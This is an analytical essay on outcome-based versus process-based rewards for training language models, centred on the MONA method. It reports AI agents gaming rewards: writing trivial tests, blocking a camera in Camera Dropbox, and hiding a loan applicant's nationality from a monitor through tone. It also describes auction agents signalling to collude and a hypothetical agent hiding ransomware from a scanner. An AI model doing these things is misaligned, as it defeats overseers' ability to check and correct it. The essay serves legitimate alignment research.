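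This result depends on a separate grader that had learned from experts. If the prover's own verdict had been the only reward, the prover could most easily have raised it by declaring every proof correct. Self-praise can also mislead a separate judge. Mahmoud and colleagues cite earlier work in which models did this to the judge applying the rubric by adding long evaluations of their own answers.

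### Forecasts, policies and research plans

The results of some tasks arrive too late to train on, as in Ought's example of a vaccine's long-term effects. Forecasting is the easiest of these tasks, because many questions resolve within weeks. A developer can ask the model for a probability, wait for the outcome, and compute a reward from the Brier score. The reward is minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Over many questions, a model gets the most reward by giving its honest probability.

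GRPO can spoil this property. Suppose an event has a 70 per cent chance of happening, and a group contains one forecast of 70 per cent and one of 90 per cent.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for forecasting 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 |
| Reward for forecasting 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 |
| Advantage of the 90% forecast, without dividing by the standard deviation | +0.04 | −0.16 | −0.02 |
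| Advantage of the 90% forecast in ordinary GRPO | +1 | −1 | +0.40 |

The accurate forecast has the higher average reward. But dividing by the standard deviation makes every win and loss the same size, so the overconfident forecast gains because it is closer to the result more often. Training would push the policy towards certainty. Leaving out the division fixes this particular problem.

Forecasting rewards are also noisy. In this example, a developer would need more than 80 resolved questions before the difference in average reward reached twice its standard error. Taking more attempts at one question doesn't help, since all are scored against the same result. Old questions are plentiful, but a model may have read the results in pretraining. Only questions that resolved after its training data ends are safe, and they can't include a thirty-year forecast. A developer who trains on short-term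 questions has to hope that the skill carries over to long-term ones.

Policy advice is harder to score than a forecast. Once an event has happened, a program can score all 16 forecasts in a group. If a model makes 16 different recommendations on housing policy, a government can follow at most one of them, and nobody observes what the others would have done. The result of the chosen policy also depends on other factors, such as the economy and the next election. GRPO needs a reward for every attempt, so the developer has to estimate the missing rewards with a simulation or somebody's judgement, and the model can exploit the errors in either.

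Research strategy has the same difficulty. A program can check whether an experiment ran or a proof passed, but it may take years to learn whether the question was worth asking, and the questions that weren't pursued leave no results for comparison. One alternative to waiting for results is to score the plan itself. According to Mahmoud and colleagues, a 2025 paper on training AI co-scientists with rubric rewards raises the concern that when a model grades its own work, the gains may not carry over to stronger judges. Research plans, unlike R1's programs, have no quick test that would show whether a higher score means a better plan.

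## What the record says about goals defined by process

Safety researchers took an interest in process rewards because a system that aims to act in an approved way seems to have less reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown than one that aims at a result. The success of training on final answers looks like bad news for them. The pessimistic argument runs as follows:

1. A process-based objective avoids much of the convergent instrumental pressure that comes with goals about results.
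2. In 2024 and 2025, rewarding outcomes produced better reasoning models than rewarding process.
3. So systems with process-based objectives can't compete with systems that pursue outcomes.
4. So developers will build systems that pursue outcomes.

The word "process" has different meanings in the first two lines. In the comparisons of 2024 and 2025, a process reward was a score for each part of a written solution. Safety writers were mostly thinking of a series of actions in the world, and of whether training gives an early action credit for what happens later. A developer can adopt either kind of process reward without the other.

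### Step scores can still reward gaining control

Suppose an agent has ten steps to repair a company's database, and a judge scores each step from 0 to 1. The agent can begin the repair at once or first ask for administrator access to all the company's systems. The judge gives the request a low score, but the extra access makes the later steps go more smoothly.

| First step | Its score | Score of each later step | Total |
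|---|---|---|---|
| Begin the repair | 0.8 | 0.7 | 7.1 |
| Ask for access to everything | 0.4 | 0.9 | 8.5 |

An algorithm that maximises the total will favour the request. Even if the judge gave the request 0, the total would be 8.1. This is a process reward in the usual sense, because nobody scored the final state of the database, but it creates the pressure that process-based objectives were meant to avoid.

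Much training with process reward models (PRMs) has this property. For instance, the process version of GRPO credits each token with the step scores from its own step to the end. Potential-based shaping cancels the added rewards, but this only restores whatever policy the outcome reward favoured.

A judge can also introduce the pressure directly through the step scores. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. For example, a judge who gives marks for securing a larger budget, because larger budgets usually help, teaches the agent to secure larger budgets.

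So the first premise is false for step scores in general. It is more plausible for a narrower proposal, in which each action is rewarded only for how good it looks at the time.

### Approving one action at a time

Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, discussed such a proposal under the name process-based supervision, citing Ought's essay. His version works roughly like this:

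1. The AI thinks about what to do next, without access to the internet or to people.
2. It proposes one action, such as sending a particular email.
3. For a sample of proposals, an overseer judges how good the action looks before anyone carries it out.
4. Training adjusts only the thinking that led to that proposal.

Outside these audits, the proposed actions go ahead, so the AI can still get things done. But training never rewards an action based on its actual effects in the world. If an email wins the AI an ally who helps it a week later, that doesn't make the AI more likely to send such emails.

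Unlike Ought's plan, Karnofsky's version doesn't require small components. The AI may think for hours in a way no human can follow, as long as it does so in isolation. The "process" that people supervise is the series of proposals, not the chain of thought behind each one.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The two methods choose an action to maximise different sums:

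ordinary reinforcement learning: reward for this action + expected rewards for all later actions

MONA: reward for this action + overseer's approval of this action

The approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. An agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer can recognize as useful. In the database example, the agent is rewarded for asking for access only if the overseer thinks the request is a good idea in itself.

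Farquhar and colleagues state the safety benefit as a theorem about control incentives. An agent has a control incentive over anything it could score higher by controlling. For an ordinary agent this includes every later state and reward, while for a MONA agent it includes only the immediate state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent therefore still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about its current action.

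MONA sets two conditions, and the earlier methods for training on steps meet them only in part.

| Method | Does the step score depend on results? | Does a step get credit for later rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | Yes, through an answer key | Yes |
| DeepMind's step-by-step selection, 2022 | Partly, since its PRM started as an outcome model | No |
| Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards | Yes, through the prover's success | Only through the added outcome reward |
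| DM-PRM, for household and shopping agents | Weakly | Only through the added outcome reward |
| MONA | No | No |

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues gave ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA the same rewards for each step in all three of their main experiments. The two methods differed only in whether earlier steps received credit for the rewards of later ones.

In the first experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A judge scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how well they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was gaming the reward for passing tests by writing tests that were easy to pass. When asked for a function to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, each with a list that was already sorted, and then wrote a function that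 returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. It scored lower than the ordinary agent on self-written tests but higher on hidden ones. The paper shows these scores only as curves, averaged over ten runs of each method.

The MONA agent's reward did not favour thorough tests, because coverage did not affect the judge's score. The agent presumably kept the base model's habit of writing reasonable tests because training did not discourage it. The set-up was also somewhat artificial. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the team left room for improvement by telling it that it was a bad programmer and should write incorrect solutions.

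In the second experiment, the model first wrote a monitored summary of a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application based on the summary alone. The team built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, and the applicant's cash flow only 70 per cent of the time. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

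The MONA agent scored roughly 0.4. The ordinary agent scored well above that, and nearly perfectly according to a blog post by Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, also called *MONA*. The ordinary agent's summaries hardly ever triggered the monitor, but they conveyed the applicant's nationality through tone. Given two applications that differed only in nationality, it described the English applicant's finances in more doubtful terms than the Welsh applicant's, and in this data the English applicants were the ones to reject. Swapping the nationalities made the ordinary agent's decisions much worse, but not the MONA agent's.

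In one run, the team accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The model still hid it, so the hiding didn't depend on the penalty. The team thinks the base model was already reluctant to mention nationality, and that the model learned during training to work around that reluctance.

In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent pushes boxes around a small grid. It should push one box into a hole, at which point a camera detects the box and ends the game. But each box earns 1 point, so the agent can score more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates for neural-network agents, using data released by the original team. With ordinary training, agents hacked the reward in 91.5 per cent of games and behaved as intended in 7.7 per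 cent. With MONA, they hacked it in 0 per cent and behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent.

That impressive contrast came from runs in which the overseer had perfect foresight, because the team calculated its approval from a policy that already solved the task as intended. In a simpler version of the game, Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval. The agent then had to optimise over more steps to do well, although some settings gave good performance and no hacking even with a lot of noise. It also had to optimise over more steps to solve the task when it received no approval at all. The agent could safely optimise further ahead when blocking the camera took more boxes, but a developer would rarely know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

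MONA will nearly always earn less of the reward that the developer measures, because it doesn't maximise the total. In the loan experiment it gave up about 0.6 of a possible 1, or 30 percentage points of accuracy, but all of that reward depended on using information the designers had forbidden. On the coding task, real performance improved. These tasks were built to contain a reward hack, so they don't show how much performance MONA would lose on a task whose reward is sound.

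In a fourth experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Both could have profited by taking turns winning at a very low price. During ordinary training, they found several ways to signal to each other but failed to settle into collusion. Optimising over a long horizon creates an incentive to find such schemes, but training isn't always good enough to find them.

### Approval that looks at results

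The easiest way to score steps automatically is to check the outcomes they lead to. Math-Shepherd finishes each solution several times, and PROVER reruns an agent's task from a chosen point. MONA rules out scoring steps this way. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues scored each summary by passing it to a frozen copy of the model and checking whether the copy made the right decision. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to the right decision, and nationality again drove the results.

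The paper arranges the possible kinds of approval on a scale. At the safe end, the overseer judges whether the action would help in a plan that the overseer could carry out. A slightly less restrictive option is to forecast how useful the action will be if the agent continues in its own way, and the team expects this often to be the best choice. The overseer could also get the forecast from a prediction market, but traders might spot the hidden nationality and predict a high score without explaining why. Simulations are further along the scale. At the far end, the overseer observes what actually happens, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

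This puts the safety proposal at odds with much of the recent work on step rewards. The step rewards with the best claim to be competitive, such as PROVER and Setlur and colleagues' progress rewards, rely heavily on results, which a developer following MONA's rules couldn't use.

Heath tried replacing the perfect overseer with a learned one, built from two small models that predicted whether an action belonged to intended or to hacking behaviour. The best run showed no hacking, but it achieved the intended behaviour in only 11.9 per cent of games. It had trained for 1,536 steps, against about a million in the original work, so the low figure mostly reflects too little training. The lack of hacking is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that can barely push one box into a hole has had little chance to learn to block a camera.

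### The 2025 comparisons took place inside one step

The second premise is weakly supported, since nobody published a controlled comparison at R1's scale and several smaller ones favoured adding step scores. The bigger problem is that R1-Zero's whole attempt at a mathematics problem was a single step as Farquhar and colleagues define it, because a step ends only when a reward or a response from the environment arrives. R1-Zero wrote thousands of tokens without any response, and then a program checked the answer.

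The choice between answer keys and process reward models was therefore about how to train the reasoning within one step, which MONA doesn't restrict. A developer could reward an hour of private reasoning only for the quality of the final proposal, much as DeepSeekMath-V2's training rewarded a finished proof, and still not pass credit from one action in the world back to the one before. If outcome rewards are the best way to train a chain of thought, MONA can accommodate them. That would be a problem for Ought's plan, which depended on supervising the reasoning in small pieces.

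A 2022 DeepMind experiment with word problems comes closer to testing the narrower proposal. One policy was trained on solutions built by choosing the next step that the process reward model (PRM) scored highest. It was between almost zero and about 3 percentage points less accurate than the policy trained against an outcome reward model, depending on how the system chose the final answer. The test isn't clean, because the PRM had started as an outcome model and grade-school problems need little planning.

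### Whether the result carries over to tasks without outcomes

Outcome rewards had the advantage on mathematics and code because every attempt could be given a check that was quick, inexpensive and hard to fool. The comparison with process rewards changes on tasks where any of these conditions is missing. The success of outcome rewards therefore shows that process-based objectives can't compete only if the advantage also holds on the tasks that matter.

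For a thirty-year forecast or a question of public policy, an outcome-trained system has no outcome to train on. Its developer has to use a judge's opinion of the whole answer, as in rubric training, or a quick proxy such as whether readers liked the advice. The alternative to an overseer who approves actions in advance is then another fallible judge rather than an answer key. People already rely on process for such work. In one of Ought's examples, engineers couldn't launch a few thousand James Webb Space Telescopes and keep the design that did best. They expected the telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

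Many valuable tasks lie between these extremes. A company can measure an agent's sales, or the time users spend on a website, within days. These results are plentiful but incomplete, since sales figures don't show which customers the agent misled. Outcome training will probably score better on these measures. Whether it also produces better work depends on how much the measures can be gamed. In MONA's coding experiment, the agent with the higher measured score wrote worse programs.

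A mathematical argument also suggests that MONA can produce capable agents. Suppose the overseer's approval equals the chance that a human expert would succeed if the expert took over after the action. An agent that always picks the action with the highest approval will do at least as well as the expert. If the expert's usual first move leads to success half the time, but the expert would succeed 60 per cent of the time after a different first move, the agent makes the different move. It can improve on the expert again at the next choice. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that with an ideal approval function the method finds the best possible policy.

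Both theorems assume that the overseer's estimates are exact, but in practice an overseer has to guess. The counterexample given with the theorems is Move 37, a move AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol that top players thought was a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. A human overseer would have rated it poorly. When success depends on ideas whose value no overseer can see in advance, a method that rewards only approved ideas will do worse than one that tries ideas without approval and rewards those that win.

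### A small cost that DeepSeek accepted

The only measured case of a leading developer giving up performance for better-behaved reasoning is R1's reward for staying in one language, and the loss was small. The reward equalled the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language, so a chain of 1,000 words with 50 in the wrong language would earn 0.95.

*DeepSeek-R1* checks whether the language reward reduces performance by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. The model mixed languages more and more when trained without the reward. Adding the reward kept the language consistent and left mathematics performance about the same, but coding performance fell slightly. The paper gives the results as curves, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

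A difference of 0.05 in the language reward can matter even when the right answer earns a reward of 1, because GRPO compares attempts within a group. If four attempts all get the right answer, and two of them earn 0.95 for language and the other two earn 1, the answer reward cancels out and the advantages are −1 and +1. On problems the policy has already mastered, training then acts almost entirely on language. This probably helps to explain how such a small reward could keep the language steady.

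DeepSeek kept the reward because people prefer readable output, accepting a small alignment tax despite competition from other developers. This is evidence against the idea that developers will drop any constraint on process that slightly lowers performance. But the constraint was easy to check, hardly affected the content of the reasoning, and made the product more pleasant to use. Requiring an overseer to approve every action an agent takes would be a much greater burden, and users might never notice the benefit.

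### From a rewarded answer to a goal

The last premise moves from how developers train systems to what those systems pursue. R1-Zero's reward for each attempt depended on a passage of at most 65,536 tokens. Money and computing power could not have helped the model during the attempt, and nothing that happened afterwards could affect the reward. Such training selects for solving problems and gives no obvious push towards a goal about the state of the world.

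A model does not have to adopt its reward as a goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The robot is attending to rubbish and bins at the time, so training strengthens its habits of noticing rubbish and picking it up. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no particular reason to want to press it. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that would reliably choose the reward over the completed task if it could have only one.

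The essay is mostly about an agent that learns about the world during training, and it says that starting from a pretrained language model might make a difference. It does make some difference, because a language model has been trained on a great deal of text about rewards and AI systems that seek them before reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning can strengthen. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misalignment as increasingly resembling a drive to perform well in training and evaluations. It considers systems with this drive safer in many ways than ones that scheme towards their own goals, but still a serious concern.

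This gap between reward and goal weakens the optimists' case as much as the pessimists'. Training on approval need not produce a model that cares only about approval, just as training on results need not produce one that cares about results. An overseer approves of actions that seem likely to work. An agent that wants the project to succeed and an agent that wants only approval will both usually propose such actions. Both earn the same reward, so training with MONA doesn't favor one over the other. Their behavior differs when the agent sees an action that would serve its own aims and that no overseer is about to judge.

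*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) makes the general point that reward-seeking, a collection of habits tied to particular situations, and an almost arbitrary long-term goal can all produce behaviour that scores well in training. Its sequel, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that models which behave almost identically in training can act very differently once deployed. A reward scheme can usefully change which behaviour training strengthens, but it doesn't determine the motive behind that behaviour.

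### Longer tasks and the price of an overseer

Results from single-attempt problems may be a poor guide to agents that act for hours or days. Farquhar and colleagues argue that outcome rewards over long periods strengthen the incentive to pursue common instrumental goals, because an agent has time to acquire something and then use it. The MONA paper describes a hypothetical agent that is rewarded for the profit it makes using a computer and happens to discover the strategy of sending emails that install ransomware. A simple scanner catches the malicious code. If the developer then trains the agent against the scanner with ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. A MONA agent would benefit from compressing the code only if an overseer considered the compression useful.

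With the large agent training runs of late 2026, developers have already moved toward rewarding a whole run by its final result, which in effect means choosing a long horizon. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025, which they thought too weak to need it, and recommended closer monitoring instead. Longer runs strengthen both the case for MONA and the commercial case against it.

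Approving actions takes a lot of human time. R1-Zero made about 5.3 million attempts during training. If a person took one minute to judge a single action in each attempt, the work would take about 88,000 hours, or 44 years of full-time work. With fifty actions per attempt, it would take 2,200 years. A developer could have people judge only a small fraction of the actions, but would probably train a model to imitate the overseer instead, and policies can exploit learned judges. Under MONA, an exploit at least has to work on the current action, because the agent gets no reward for making the judge easier to fool later.

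The overseer also has to know enough about the task to judge the agent's proposals. Two hundred steps into a debugging job, an agent might propose rerunning one test with a longer time limit because of something odd it saw at step 40. To an overseer who hasn't followed the work, a thousand similar proposals would sound equally sensible, though only one would find the fault. Nothing else in MONA's training pushes the agent towards the useful one. Unless the overseer retraces much of the job, which may take nearly as much work as doing it, they will favour proposals that sound good to a newcomer.

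Small errors of approval matter less on simple tasks. A reply under the blog post gives the example of an agent booking a restaurant table. A careless overseer might approve a click on "Menu", but at the next step the overseer can see where the agent has ended up and will approve going back. The agent wastes some clicks but still books the table. For computer use, the reply recommends showing the overseer the immediate effect of each action, which is slightly less strict but avoids many silly mistakes.

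Developers also have more options between process and outcome rewards than the pessimistic argument suggests. They can propagate reward back over three or four actions but not three hundred, and in Camera Dropbox a slightly longer horizon improved performance before it led to hacking. Ought thought the world would probably be in good shape if most systems were largely process-based and used small amounts of outcome optimisation. A commenter on Ought's essay added a commercial reason to keep systems modular. A maker of robot arms can buy a general vision network and a general control network more cheaply than it can train one network from camera to motor, because many customers share the cost of the parts. Modular systems are easier to supervise, though each part may still have learned from outcomes.

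### What each side can claim

The pessimistic argument is reasonable even without the evidence from R1. Training on whole runs is easier wherever results can be measured, it will usually produce higher scores on those measurements, and no published experiment shows MONA matching ordinary reinforcement learning on a long, realistic task. Developers under competitive pressure will therefore tend to train agents on results over increasingly long periods. But pessimists can't claim that anyone has tried process-based objectives of this kind at scale and found that they performed worse. It also doesn't follow that the resulting systems will pursue results as goals of their own.

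Using final-answer rewards to train the chain of thought is compatible with step-by-step approval of actions. Three experiments found that approval had the expected benefit when the reward had a flaw that took several steps to exploit. The alternatives to approval are also much weaker on tasks with no usable outcome. But those experiments used small or contrived tasks, and the cleanest result relied on an overseer who already knew the answer. There is no evidence yet that a learned overseer can supply enough foresight to train a capable agent without looking at results.
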